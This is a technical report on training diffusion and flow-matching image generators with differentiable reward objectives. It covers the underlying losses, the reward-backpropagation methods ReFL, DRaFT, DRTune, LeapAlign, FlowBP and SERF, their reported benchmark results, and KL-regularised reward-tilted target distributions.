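# Differentiable alignment objectives in the training of diffusion models

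## How diffusion models are trained, and what an alignment objective adds

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images, video, sound or other data by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. The lecture notes for a 2026 MIT course describe diffusion models and the closely related flow matching as the basis of the best image, audio and video generators. Researchers also use diffusion models to design drugs and to control robots.

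Developers usually build a diffusion model in two stages. First they train it to imitate a large collection of examples, such as images with captions. Then they adjust it to suit its users, so that, for example, images match their prompts and hands have five fingers. An alignment objective expresses these preferences as a term in the training loss, the number that training minimizes. If the term is differentiable, calculus gives the direction in which a small change to the output would lower that term, and training can follow that direction as it did in the first stage.

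In this field, "alignment" usually means fit to human preferences, as it does in *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026). Some researchers extend it to rules about outputs, such as a ban on nudity. It seldom refers to whether an AI system pursues goals of its own.

### Mixing noise in and learning to take it out

Training begins with a clean example x_0, say a photograph stored as a long list of pixel values, and a list ε of random numbers of the same length, drawn from a standard normal distribution. The noise level t, a number between 0 and 1, fixes the proportions in which the training program mixes the two:

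x_t = (1 − t)·x_0 + t·ε

Throughout this report, t = 0 means a clean output and t = 1 means pure noise, as in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026). Papers differ on this convention, and *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) puts the noise at 0 and the data at 1.

As t rises, the mixture moves in a straight line from the photograph to the noise, and its velocity along that line is ε − x_0. The network receives the mixture, the noise level and the prompt c, and it has to predict this velocity. The flow-matching loss is its average squared error:

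L_FM(θ) = E‖v_θ(x_t, t, c) − (ε − x_0)‖²

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable weights, v_θ for its prediction, and E for the average over examples, noise draws and noise levels. Suppose a single pixel is white, with white coded as 1 and black as −1. If the noise draw is −0.5 and t is 0.4, the mixture is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = 0.4, and the correct velocity is −0.5 − 1 = −1.5. A prediction of −1.2 gives a squared error of 0.3² = 0.09, and gradient descent adjusts the weights slightly to bring the next prediction closer to −1.5.

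Earlier diffusion models, including the one in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), predict the noise ε instead of the velocity. Simple algebra converts either prediction into the other, and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two losses differ only in how much weight they give each noise level. "Diffusion model" can therefore refer to both kinds, which *Diffusion Models and Gaussian Flow Matching* (Gao, Hoogeboom and colleagues, 2025) describes as two forms of the same method.

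The network cannot predict every velocity exactly because, as *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling* (2025) explains, many different pairs of photograph and noise produce the same mixture. An average minimises squared error, so a well-trained network predicts the average velocity over all the pairs that could have produced the mixture it is given. Much of the dispute about alignment objectives stems from this averaging.

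### From noise to a finished output

To generate something new, a program called the sampler starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, lowering the noise level a little each time. The simplest sampler uses the Euler update:

x_(i−1) = x_i − h_i·v_i

In this formula, v_i is the predicted velocity at step i and h_i is how much the noise level falls in that step. A rollout is one complete run from noise to output. Wang and colleagues use rollouts of 25 steps in training and 50 in evaluation.

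The same velocity also yields a shortcut. Following it all the way to t = 0 in a single jump gives the one-step clean estimate, which many papers call the Tweedie estimate:

x̂_0 = x_t − t·v

Estimating the clean output from a noisy state takes almost no extra computation, as *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) points out, because the sampler has already computed the velocity. Since the velocity is an average, the estimate is the mean of all the clean outputs that could have produced the noisy state.

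To illustrate both procedures, suppose the training data are single pixels, half black (−1) and half white (+1). The ideal clean estimate is then exactly x̂_0 = tanh((1 − t)·x_t / t²), and the ideal velocity is (x_t − x̂_0)/t. A rollout in four equal steps, starting from a noise value of 0.80, goes as follows.

| Noise level t | Sample x_t | Velocity v | One-step clean estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
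| 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| 0.50 | 0.49 | −0.53 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | −1.53 | 1.00 |
| 0.00 | 1.00 | | |

The first Euler update is 0.80 − 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.60. The clean estimate at that point is 0.60 − 0.75 × 0.45, or about 0.26. The rollout ends at 1.00, a white pixel, but the first clean estimate is 0.00, a mid-grey that never occurs in the data. Pure noise contains no information about the pixel, so the estimate is the average of black and white. For photographs, the same averaging produces a blurry image.

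### What imitation leaves out

The flow-matching loss compares the network's predictions only with the training data, and it gives a clumsy drawing with a wrong caption as much weight as a fine photograph with an accurate one. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) attributes several faults to this reliance on the training data, which are noisy and differ from what users ask for. The resulting models drew deformed limbs and the wrong number of objects, chose styles that most people dislike, and sometimes produced violent or discriminatory content. Image quality has improved a great deal since then, but *CRAFT* (2026) reports that text-to-image models still often fail to match human preferences.

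Imitating the training data more closely would not necessarily produce better images. The standard losses approximate the likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the training data. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) note in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* that researchers who changed the loss to follow the likelihood more strictly often got worse-looking images. Xu's team made a more direct comparison in *ImageReward*, ranking six image generators by eye and by FID, a standard measure of the distance between generated images and real ones. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.09, close to none. DALL-E 2 had the best FID but came third with the human judges, whose favourite, Openjourney, came fifth on FID. The correlation is only indicative, because the comparison covered just six models, the researchers were the judges, and the FID scores came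 from a different set of prompts.

Developers can also retrain the model on a smaller, better dataset. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, class this as standard fine-tuning, which changes the data but keeps the same loss. It works for qualities that good examples can demonstrate, but helps little with others, such as file size. Captions rarely mention file size, as Black and colleagues observe, so a user cannot ask for a small file in the prompt, although any computer can measure the size of the result.

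### Adding a criterion to the loss

An alignment objective adds to imitation a criterion, which states in words what people want from the outputs, and a reward, which stands in for that criterion. The reward is a function r(x_0, c) that scores a finished output x_0 for a prompt c. A black-box reward returns only this score, while a differentiable reward also has a reward gradient, the direction in which a small change to the output raises the score fastest.

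Nearly every aligned loss has the same general form:

loss = (imitation, or distance from a reference model) + λ × (failure to meet the criterion)

The weight λ sets how much the criterion counts. Xu and colleagues keep the ordinary pre-training loss on captioned images and add a weighted loss that falls as the reward rises.

The other option needs no training images. Developers freeze a copy of the pretrained model, the reference model, and penalise the trained model for straying from it. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they part. With the sign turned round, so that higher is better, the objective is:

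maximise E[r(x_0, c)] − β·KL(p_θ ‖ p_ref)

Here p_θ and p_ref are the output distributions of the trained model and the reference model. Computing this KL penalty directly on finished images is hard, so Uehara and colleagues add up the divergences of the individual sampling steps. If both models add Gaussian noise of the same variance at a step, the divergence at that step is the squared distance between their predicted means, divided by twice the variance. The penalty therefore measures how differently the two models denoise the same noisy state. The objective's ideal solution is the reward-tilted distribution, which reweights the reference model's outputs in favour of high rewards.

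The first term is kept because a reward is only a stand-in for the intended criterion, and training can exploit its flaws. Reward hacking occurs when the reward rises but the outputs don't satisfy that criterion. For example, one of the rewards that Black and colleagues use is an aesthetic score fitted to 176,000 human image ratings, in which the highest-rated images were mostly artworks. A model trained hard on that score could raise it by turning a requested photograph into a painting. Lai and colleagues describe a trade-off set by β. When β is small, the reward dominates, outputs become less varied and reward hacking becomes more likely. A large β keeps the model close to the reference, but the reward improves little.

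### Rewards for finished outputs, training on noisy ones

In the general form, the reward is a function of the finished output x_0, but each training update concerns the network's behaviour at some noisy state x_t. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies this mismatch as a core challenge of the field. The human judgements behind most rewards have the same limit, because annotators can compare two finished pictures but cannot tell which of two noisy images will turn out better.

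Scoring the one-step clean estimate, the obvious remedy, can give the wrong reward because the estimate is an average of possible finished outputs, and the reward of an average can differ from the average of the rewards. Suppose the reward for the toy pixel is x², so that pure black and pure white, the only possible finished outputs, both earn 1. The clean estimates along the rollout in the table instead earn 0, 0.07, 0.56 and 1. At t = 1, the gradient of the reward at the estimate is also zero, so it indicates no direction.

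Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in real images. They ran 40-step rollouts for one prompt from different noise draws and scored the estimate of the clean image at each step. Every score was low up to step 15. The better images began to stand out between steps 15 and 30, but the scores reliably separated good rollouts from bad ones only after step 30.

Training on only the last steps would avoid the bad estimates, but it may also leave out the steps that matter most. *Stepwise Credit Assignment* found the largest gains in estimated reward at the early, noisy steps, which it attributes to the model setting the picture's composition there. Some of that gain may be an artefact of the estimate sharpening. In the pixel example, sharpening alone raises the estimated reward from 0 to 1 while the true expected reward stays the same.

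Researchers have tried to fix how intermediate steps are scored. *Stepwise Credit Assignment* replaces the single jump with five smaller ones. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) trains a reward model on noisy states and lets its uncertainty depend on the noise level. *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (2026) predicts the final reward from the diffusion model's internal activity partway through a rollout. A cruder method gives every step of a rollout the score of its finished output. That score comes from an actual output, but according to *TDM-R1* (2026), using it this way biases the credit assigned to the intermediate steps.

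These repairs reflect four broader views of how to incorporate a criterion into training. Recent surveys, such as those in *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) and in the paper by Wang and colleagues, divide the methods similarly.

- Direct reward backpropagation treats the rollout as one long differentiable formula and carries the reward gradient back through some or all of its steps to the network's weights.
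- A second group of researchers first decides what distribution the outputs ought to have, usually the reward-tilted one, and then trains the model to sample from it.
- Preference methods such as Diffusion-DPO rewrite the denoising loss so that, compared with the reference model, the trained model denoises the image people preferred more accurately than the one they rejected.
- Policy-gradient methods, which Black and colleagues helped to introduce, treat each denoising step as a decision and make the steps of highly scored rollouts more probable, so that even a black-box reward will do.

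## The case for differentiating the reward through the sampler

Supporters of direct reward backpropagation point out that the whole rollout is differentiable. If the reward is too, the chain rule gives the exact direction in which a small change to the weights raises the generated image's score. A method that uses only scores has to estimate this direction by trial. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, object that reinforcement learning discards useful information when a gradient is available. A score is one number per image, while the reward gradient for a 512 × 512 colour image has 786,432 numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel.

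Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeapAlign* that the popular policy-gradient methods came from language models. A language model picks discrete words, and gradients can't pass through that choice, so developers had to work from scores. Image generators don't have this obstacle, and Liang's team sees the randomness that policy gradients add to training as an avoidable drawback.

Early results supported the claim that differentiating the reward through the sampler is faster. Clark and colleagues used this approach to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator from 2022, raising the aesthetic score described in the previous section more than 200 times faster than the policy-gradient algorithm of Black and colleagues. The test was narrow, with 45 animal names as prompts and the score itself as the measure of success. The images improved at first, but further training made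 them all look much alike.

### The gradient through the rollout

The objective is the average reward E[r(x_0, c)] over prompts and starting noise. Neither the prompts nor the noise depends on the weights θ, so the gradient can move inside the average:

∇_θ E[r(x_0, c)] = E[(∂x_0/∂θ)ᵀ · ∇r(x_0, c)]

Here ∇r is the reward gradient, and ∂x_0/∂θ describes how the finished output changes with the weights. To find the second factor, number the steps from N (pure noise) down to 1 and differentiate the Euler update x_(i−1) = x_i − h_i·v_i:

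∂x_(i−1)/∂θ = (I − h_i·J_i) · ∂x_i/∂θ − h_i · ∂v_i/∂θ

The weights affect the new sample in two ways. They set the velocity at this step, which gives the last term, with x_i held fixed. They also shaped the sample x_i at all the steps before it, which gives the first term. The Jacobian J_i is the table of numbers that records how each component of the velocity responds to each component of x_i, and I is the identity matrix. Applying the rule at every step, from noise to image, gives:

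∂x_0/∂θ = −Σ_i h_i · (I − h_1·J_1) · … · (I − h_(i−1)·J_(i−1)) · ∂v_i/∂θ

The sum has one term for each step. The term for the last step, i = 1, has no product in front of it, while the term for the first step, i = N, has a product of N − 1 factors.

A computer evaluates this formula backwards, a procedure called backpropagation. It starts with the reward gradient at the finished image and carries it back through the sampler to step i. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes the result as a "gradient image" of the same format as the noisy image at that step. It gives the change to the noisy image that would most raise the final score. Applying the chain rule once more converts this into a change to the weights.

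### Two costs

The first problem is memory. Backpropagating through a network requires its activations, the intermediate values computed on the forward pass, and a rollout of 50 steps produces 50 sets of them. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, put the memory needed for ordinary training of Stable Diffusion at about 20 gigabytes for a single image, so backpropagating through the full rollout would take about a terabyte.

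They reduced the memory requirement in two ways. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, in this case 800,000 numbers instead of 800 million, which halved the requirement to about 500 gigabytes. Gradient checkpointing stores only some of the activations and recomputes the rest during the backward pass, which cut the requirement to 15 gigabytes but roughly doubled the computation per training step. Models have since grown. FLUX.1-dev, which most of the recent experiments use, has 12 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues consider it infeasible to store activations for a full rollout at that scale.

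Checkpointing doesn't address the second problem, the long product of Jacobian factors. If each factor enlarges the gradient by 1.1, 50 of them enlarge it about 117 times, and the early steps dominate the update. If each factor is 0.9, the gradient shrinks to half a percent of its original size. The toy pixel from the previous section is an extreme case of shrinking. At its last step the clean estimate is already 1.00, and the factor is about 0.00002. The pixel will turn out white whatever small change the earlier steps make. The gradient is exact, but it describes only the effect of small changes, so a reward for black gives those steps almost no signal.

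Exploding gradients have been the more visible problem in practice. Clark and colleagues found that gradients grew with the number of steps they passed through, and that capping their size helped only partly. *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reports that they rose rapidly from about 15 steps. When Prabhudesai and colleagues backpropagated through the full rollout, the model produced the same image for every prompt within two passes over the training data. They attributed this to over-optimising the reward, not to faulty gradients. The two explanations are hard to separate because shortening the backward pass relieves both problems.

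### Shorter backward passes, 2023 and 2024

*ImageReward* (Xu et al.) introduced ReFL, the first method of this kind for text-to-image models. ReFL runs the sampler without recording gradients, stops at a random late step, estimates the clean image in one step, and scores that estimate. Only one network call takes part in the backward pass, so the gradient of the estimate is −t_i·∂v_i/∂θ, where t_i is the noise level at the stopping step. ReFL has no Jacobian product and needs little memory, but it never trains the early steps, and it scores an estimate instead of a finished image.

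Clark and colleagues first backpropagated the reward gradient through all 50 sampling steps, using LoRA and checkpointing, in a method they called DRaFT. They then tried DRaFT-K, which backpropagates through only the last K steps, with K set to 1, 5, 10, 30 and 50. On a reward trained on human preferences, smaller values of K gave both faster training and better final scores. K = 1, which is the same as ReFL with its stopping point fixed at the last step, gave the most improvement for the computation used.

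Training only the last of 50 sampling steps works because the model uses the same weights at every noise level, so a change learned at the last step carries over to the others. Clark and colleagues tested this by using the fine-tuned weights for only part of a rollout, and found that both the early and the late steps contributed to the new style.

The final version, DRaFT-LV ("low variance"), computes several gradients from each image. It repeatedly adds fresh noise to the finished image, at the noise level of the last step, and denoises it again, then sums the gradients. With two repetitions, it learned about twice as fast as DRaFT-1 for roughly 10% more computation.

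Backpropagating through a fixed number of steps biases training towards effects that play out over a few steps. In AlignProp, Prabhudesai and colleagues therefore draw the number at random between 0 and 50 for each update, which trains every step some of the time but late steps more often. They chose this range because it did best when people judged the images. They also switched off the fine-tuned weights for ten steps at a time, and found that early steps mainly affected what the picture showed and late steps mainly affected its fine detail.

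DRTune, from Wu and colleagues, removed the Jacobian product without giving up the early steps. It places a stop-gradient on the network's input:

x_(i−1) = x_i − h_i · v_θ(stop-gradient(x_i), t_i, c)

DRTune's backward pass treats the network's input as a constant, without changing the value of x_(i−1). Every J_i disappears from the formula, each factor becomes the identity, and the gradient is a sum of −h_i·∂v_i/∂θ over the chosen steps. The steps no longer depend on one another in the backward pass, so DRTune can train only a few of them, equally spaced along the rollout. It also uses ReFL's early stop. Treating the input as a constant discards the information about how a change at one step alters the network's behaviour at the next.

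Wu and colleagues compared these methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with seven rewards, giving each method two hours on four A100 processors. One reward measured how far an image differed from its own mirror image. DRTune reduced this error to 0.055, while every other method stayed between 0.72 and 0.79. They concluded that optimizing a property of the whole layout requires training the early steps. The equal time budget makes this conclusion less certain, because AlignProp also trains the early steps and came last. Its updates are slower, so it completed fewer of them, and its gradients still contained the Jacobian product. In a separate test, adding DRTune's stop-gradient let AlignProp reach a similar reward in about half as many updates, which suggests that the product caused much of its poor performance.

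### Reaching the early steps without the full rollout

Two later methods tried to train the early steps while showing the reward model a sharp image. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, start from a finished image x_0 and add noise ε themselves, so they know exactly what they added. The network removes a small share Δ of the noise, and the known values remove the rest:

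x̂_0 = (x_t − Δ·ε_θ(x_t) − (t − Δ)·ε) / (1 − t)

Here ε_θ is the network's prediction of the noise. The formula returns the original image if the prediction is perfect; otherwise, the error in the image is the prediction error multiplied by Δ/(1 − t). At t = 0.95, where the sample is 95% noise, and with Δ = 0.025, the multiplier is 0.5, compared with 19 for an ordinary one-step estimate. The reward model therefore receives a recognisable picture even at very high noise levels. The backward pass involves a single network call, as in ReFL, and ignores how one step affects another.

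Shen's group calls this part Direct-Align. Their full method, SRPO, also changes the reward. It scores the same image twice, once with a wanted description such as "realistic" added to the prompt and once with an unwanted one, and trains on the difference. Any bias that affects both scores equally, such as a tendency to score reddish images higher, should cancel out.

Ten trained annotators and three experts then rated images for 500 prompts, a kind of human evaluation that is rare in this literature. The table gives the share of images rated "excellent" overall. The last column gives scores from HPSv2.1, the training reward, which is a model trained on human comparisons of images.

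| Model | Rated "excellent" overall | HPSv2.1 score |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, untrained | 5.3% | 0.289 |
| ReFL | 3.1% | 0.298 |
| DRaFT-LV | 4.7% | 0.296 |
| DanceGRPO (policy gradient) | 3.7% | 0.297 |
| Direct-Align alone | 3.9% | 0.294 |
| SRPO | 29.4% | 0.289 |

Every method that raised the HPSv2.1 score did slightly worse in human evaluation than the untrained model. SRPO did not change the score but did far better in human evaluation. Since Direct-Align alone did not help, most of the improvement must come from the new reward rather than the new gradient path. Shen and colleagues implemented ReFL and DRaFT-LV themselves, so better-tuned versions might narrow the gap. Even so, a higher score on the training reward is weak evidence that people will prefer the images.

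Liang and colleagues wanted to keep some of the dependence between steps that DRTune and Direct-Align throw away. Their method, LeapAlign, first runs a complete rollout without gradients. It then picks two steps at random, k and a less noisy one, j, and connects them by two straight leaps:

x̂_j = x_k − (t_k − t_j)·v_k

x̂_0 = x_j − t_j·v_j

A leap seldom lands exactly where the rollout went. LeapAlign corrects the landing point to the true value and wraps the correction in a stop-gradient, so that the reward model scores the actual finished image while the gradient flows along the leaps. The gradient has three terms:

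∂x_0/∂θ = −t_j·∂v_j/∂θ − (t_k − t_j)·∂v_k/∂θ + α·t_j·(t_k − t_j)·J_j·∂v_k/∂θ

The first two terms treat the steps separately, as DRTune does. The third, which Liang and colleagues call the nested gradient, accounts for the effect of step k on the network's input at step j. It contains one Jacobian instead of dozens, and the factor α, usually 0.3, reduces it further. The loss gives more weight to rollouts whose leaps land close to the true values.

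On FLUX.1-dev, LeapAlign raised the average HPSv2.1 score from 0.3078 to 0.4092, while DRTune reached 0.3882. Without the nested term (α = 0), LeapAlign scored 0.4064, so the term accounts for about an eighth of the lead over DRTune. At full strength (α = 1), the term lowered the score. Much of the lead must therefore come from the rest of the design, such as scoring the true final image and weighting rollouts by the accuracy of their leaps.

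### FlowBP and its four choices

In June 2026 Wang and colleagues, who had worked from LeapAlign's training protocol, published a framework called FlowBP that treats most of these methods as variations on one procedure. The program runs the full rollout without gradients and stores every sample and velocity. It then builds a second, simpler path to the same image, on which it recomputes only a few velocities with gradients switched on. All the others enter as constants. A designer has four choices to make about this path:

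- **Reward input:** the reward model can score the finished image x_0 or a one-step clean estimate.
- **Active set:** this is the set of steps, written A, whose velocities the program recomputes with gradients. Memory use grows with the size of A and not with the length of the rollout.
- **Integration weights:** each active velocity has a weight w_i, the distance that it covers along the path.
- **Bridge coupling:** the path may have a split at some step j, with a factor α between 0 and 1 that sets how much gradient crosses it.

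Together these choices determine the gradient:

∂x_0/∂θ = −Σ_(i in A) w_i·∂v_i/∂θ + α·w_j·J_j·Σ_(i in A, before j) w_i·∂v_i/∂θ

The first sum contains the direct terms, one for each active step. The second part is the nested term, where "before j" means the noisier side of the split.

Multiplying out the product (I − h_1·J_1)·(I − h_2·J_2)·… makes the formula easier to compare with the exact gradient. The expansion starts with I, followed by terms with one Jacobian, then two, and so on. The direct terms correspond to I, and the nested term keeps the one-Jacobian terms that belong to a single step j. FlowBP drops everything else. This makes explosion much less likely, since no path contains more than one Jacobian. However, the gradient is no longer the exact one that the argument for this approach started from, and the resulting bias is one of the main points in dispute with supporters of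 policy gradients.

Four earlier methods appear as settings of the formula. Full DRaFT and AlignProp do not, because they multiply many Jacobians together.

| Method | Reward model scores | Active steps | Weights | Nested term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL | one-step estimate | one random late step | noise level at that step | none |
| DRaFT-LV | one-step estimate | the last step | noise level at that step | none |
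| DRTune | one-step estimate | a spaced subset and a stopping step | Euler steps, then one jump | none |
| LeapAlign | finished image | two random steps | lengths of the two leaps | yes |
| FlowBP-Sparse | finished image | a few sampled steps | Euler steps | none |
| FlowBP-Bridge | finished image | a few sampled steps on both sides of a split | Euler steps | yes |
| FlowBP-Lagrange | finished image | several steps in each leap | polynomial weights | yes |

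The last three rows are Wang's new methods. FlowBP-Sparse replays the Euler updates, using stored velocities for the inactive steps and recomputed velocities for the active ones. The recomputed velocities equal the stored ones, so the path ends exactly at the stored image and needs no correction. Its gradient has only direct terms, as in DRTune. FlowBP-Bridge replays the rollout the same way but adds a split and a nested term.

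FlowBP-Lagrange keeps LeapAlign's two leaps and makes them more accurate. LeapAlign covers a long stretch of the rollout with the velocity from one point, although the true path curves. FlowBP-Lagrange fits a polynomial through the velocities at several points and integrates it, much as Simpson's rule estimates the area under a curve. Wang and colleagues wanted this accuracy because they had seen LeapAlign's reward collapse during training when its final leap landed far from the true image. The polynomial reduced these errors and made such a collapse less likely.

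### What the FlowBP experiments found

Wang and colleagues tested the methods on the image generators Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1-dev and FLUX.2-Klein-base, a newer model with 9 billion parameters. They used HPSv2.1 as the training reward in every run. Each run used 25-step rollouts at 512 × 512 pixels and lasted 250 or 300 updates. The training objective did not reward increases in an image's score beyond 0.55. They then generated images for 400 held-out prompts and scored them with HPSv2.1 and four measures from other scoring models. For FLUX.1-dev they also ran GenEval, which uses automatic detectors to check whether an image contains the requested objects in the right number, colour and position.

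| FLUX.1-dev | HPSv2.1 | GenEval (overall) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.3016 | 63.25 |
| ReFL | 0.3930 | 65.94 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.3900 | 68.31 |
| DRTune | 0.3920 | 66.78 |
| LeapAlign | 0.4063 | 67.44 |
| FlowBP-Sparse | 0.4081 | 68.19 |
| FlowBP-Bridge | 0.4119 | 68.75 |
| FlowBP-Lagrange | 0.4134 | 69.88 |

FlowBP-Lagrange came first on both measures. Across the three generators, the best score on each preference and quality measure came from one of the new methods, except for the match between image and prompt on FLUX.2-Klein-base, where LeapAlign led. No single variant was best throughout, and settings also differed between models. For example, the best α for FlowBP-Bridge was 0.1 on FLUX.1-dev and 1.0 on FLUX.2-Klein-base. These scores cannot be compared with those Liang and colleagues reported, because Liang's team used a different resolution, 720 × 720 pixels.

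Three years of work on the backward pass have brought a real but modest improvement over ReFL, which takes the gradient through one late step. ReFL is the simplest and oldest method in the table, yet it achieved 82% of FlowBP-Lagrange's improvement in HPSv2.1. On FLUX.2-Klein-base, it scored higher than LeapAlign, at 0.4272 against 0.4246.

Scoring the finished image instead of an estimate is fairly clearly one cause of that improvement. When Wang and colleagues made this change to ReFL and DRTune, all five measures rose for both methods. On HPSv2.1, ReFL rose from 0.3930 to 0.3993 and DRTune from 0.3920 to 0.4004. This is the cleanest comparison in the paper because only one of the four choices changed.

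The evidence on early steps is less consistent. Liang and colleagues found that drawing LeapAlign's two steps from the whole rollout gave better GenEval results than drawing them from the less noisy half, and that ReFL and DRaFT-LV changed image layout little. In Wang's experiment, however, DRaFT-LV trained only the last step and beat DRTune, LeapAlign and FlowBP-Sparse on GenEval. The training prompts may explain part of the difference, because Liang's team used prompts made with GenEval's own scripts while Wang's team used general ones. FlowBP-Sparse also seldom trains early steps, although it can. On FLUX.1-dev, its sampling is weighted so heavily towards late steps that each draw has less than a 3% chance of landing among the 12 noisiest of the 25 steps.

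Wang's comparison measures preference and quality only with learned scorers, not human judges. Several of these scorers learned from similar kinds of human comparisons, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among five independent judgements would be. Shen's results show how much such scores can differ from human opinion, for reasons covered in the later discussion of reward hacking. Wang's paper also lists only one random seed, so it is unclear whether the smaller differences, such as 0.4119 against 0.4134, would recur in a second run.

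### Using the reward gradient without the sampler

The methods in Wang's table drop most or all of the Jacobians and perform well. Passaro, Ruscio and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning*, go further and remove the sampler from the backward pass altogether. Their method, SERF, generates an image, computes the reward gradient there once and stores it. It then mixes fresh noise into the image at several noise levels, as in pre-training, and trains the network on each mixture to predict

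v_ref(x_t) − s·∇r(x_0)

Here v_ref is the reference model's velocity and s sets the strength of the reward. The minus sign is needed because the Euler update subtracts the velocity, so the sample moves in the direction that raises the reward. The reference velocity in the target also keeps the model near its starting point, which the plain reward objective does not do.

SERF assumes that the whole Jacobian product is the identity, meaning that a change to a noisy state passes unaltered to the finished image. DRTune's stop-gradient has the same effect. Passaro and colleagues prove that the resulting direction agrees, at least roughly, with the true one if the possible finished images for a given noisy state follow a simple bell-shaped distribution, though real images need not satisfy that condition. They also acknowledge that the true product can rotate the gradient as well as scale it, and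 that adjusting s cannot correct for rotation.

One experiment compared SERF with DRaFT-LV on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using PickScore, a scorer trained on human choices, as the reward. It used versions of the two models with nearly equal PickScores so that the comparison on other measures would be fair. SERF scored 1.21 on the separate ImageReward scorer, and DRaFT-LV scored 1.04. SERF's images for a given prompt were also more varied, scoring 0.095 on a diversity measure against 0.063 for DRaFT-LV, although the model scored 0.128 before reward training. These are averages over three training runs, and the differences are much larger than the variation between runs. Training took about three GPU-hours. DRaFT-LV was the only method in the comparison that backpropagates through a sampling step, so how SERF would fare against LeapAlign or FlowBP is still unknown.

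## The case for choosing a target distribution and training towards it

If the loss contains only a reward, the best possible model produces only the highest-scoring image for each prompt, and further training moves towards that model. Developers who use direct reward backpropagation usually avoid this by stopping early, but the reward doesn't determine when to stop, so they have to judge when the images are good enough.

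Supporters of a second approach first choose a target distribution of outputs, then derive a training method that leads to it. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024) object in *Adjoint Matching* that most reward methods for diffusion models largely ignore the pretrained model's distribution. They note that language model developers already train towards an explicit target that combines the pretrained model with the reward.

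### The reward-tilted distribution

The usual target comes from the objective in the first section, the expected reward minus a KL penalty. For a fixed prompt, and for any candidate distribution p, the objective is:

E_p[r(x)] − β·KL(p ‖ p_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log(p/p_ref) under p, so both terms fit inside one average:

−β·E_p[ log( p(x) / (p_ref(x)·exp(r(x)/β)) ) ]

The expression in the inner denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because its total need not be 1. Dividing it by its total, Z = E_ref[exp(r(x)/β)], gives the reward-tilted distribution:

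p*(x) = p_ref(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / Z

The penalised objective then becomes β·log Z − β·KL(p ‖ p*). The first term does not depend on p, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only at p = p*. The objective therefore has a unique maximiser, p*.

Suppose the outputs are single numbers. The reference distribution is N(0, 1), a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the reward is −(x − 2)²/2, which peaks at 2, and β = 1. Multiplying the two exponentials gives

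exp(−x²/2) · exp(−(x − 2)²/2) = exp(−(x − 1)² − 1)

This is the bell curve N(1, 1/2), apart from a constant factor. Its mean is halfway between the reference mean and the value with the highest reward, and its variance is half that of the reference. The average reward rises from −2.5 to −0.75. Maximising the reward alone would raise the average to 0, but the model would then output 2 every time.

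For other values of β, the target in this example has mean 2/(1 + β) and variance β/(1 + β), so β = 10 gives N(0.18, 0.91) and β = 0.1 gives N(1.82, 0.09).

### Steering a sampler towards the target

The formula for p* assigns probabilities to images but does not provide a way to generate them. A developer could generate many images from the reference model and keep each with a probability proportional to exp(r/β), but would discard almost all of them if high-reward images were rare. Training the sampler to produce images distributed according to p* avoids that waste.

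Stochastic optimal control is the mathematics of steering a system that moves partly at random. At each moment a controller pushes the system, and it pays for the effort and for where the system ends up. Here the system is a version of the sampler that adds fresh noise at every step, with the velocity adjusted so that the samples at each noise level keep the same distribution. The control u is the extra push that fine-tuning adds, and training minimises

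E[ ½·∫‖u(x_t, t)‖² dt − r(x_0)/β ]

Girsanov's theorem shows that the first term equals the KL divergence between the trained model's rollouts and the reference model's, given the same starting noise. This term is the continuous version of the step-by-step penalty from the first section.

The condition "given the same starting noise" causes a problem. The sampler draws its starting noise x_1 from a fixed distribution, so the best it can do is tilt the outputs separately for each draw:

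p(x_0 | x_1) = p_ref(x_0 | x_1)·exp(r(x_0)/β) / Z(x_1)

The sampler still starts from promising and unpromising noise equally often, whereas promising draws would be more common under the true target. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call this the initial value function bias. In the worked example, if the starting noise accounts for half the variance of the finished number, the solution is N(0.67, 0.56) instead of the target N(1, 0.5). If the starting noise completely determines the output, as in the ordinary Euler sampler, the solution is N(0, 1) and training changes nothing.

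Earlier researchers had proposed training a second model to choose better starting noise. Domingo-Enrich's team instead adds so much noise early in the rollout that the finished image no longer depends on where the rollout began. Z(x_1) is then the same for every draw, and the bias disappears. For the flow-matching mixture, this memoryless schedule adds noise with variance

σ²(t) = 2t/(1 − t)

per unit of t. The variance is infinite at pure noise, 2 at t = 0.5 and zero at the clean image. Their program shifts the schedule slightly to avoid dividing by zero.

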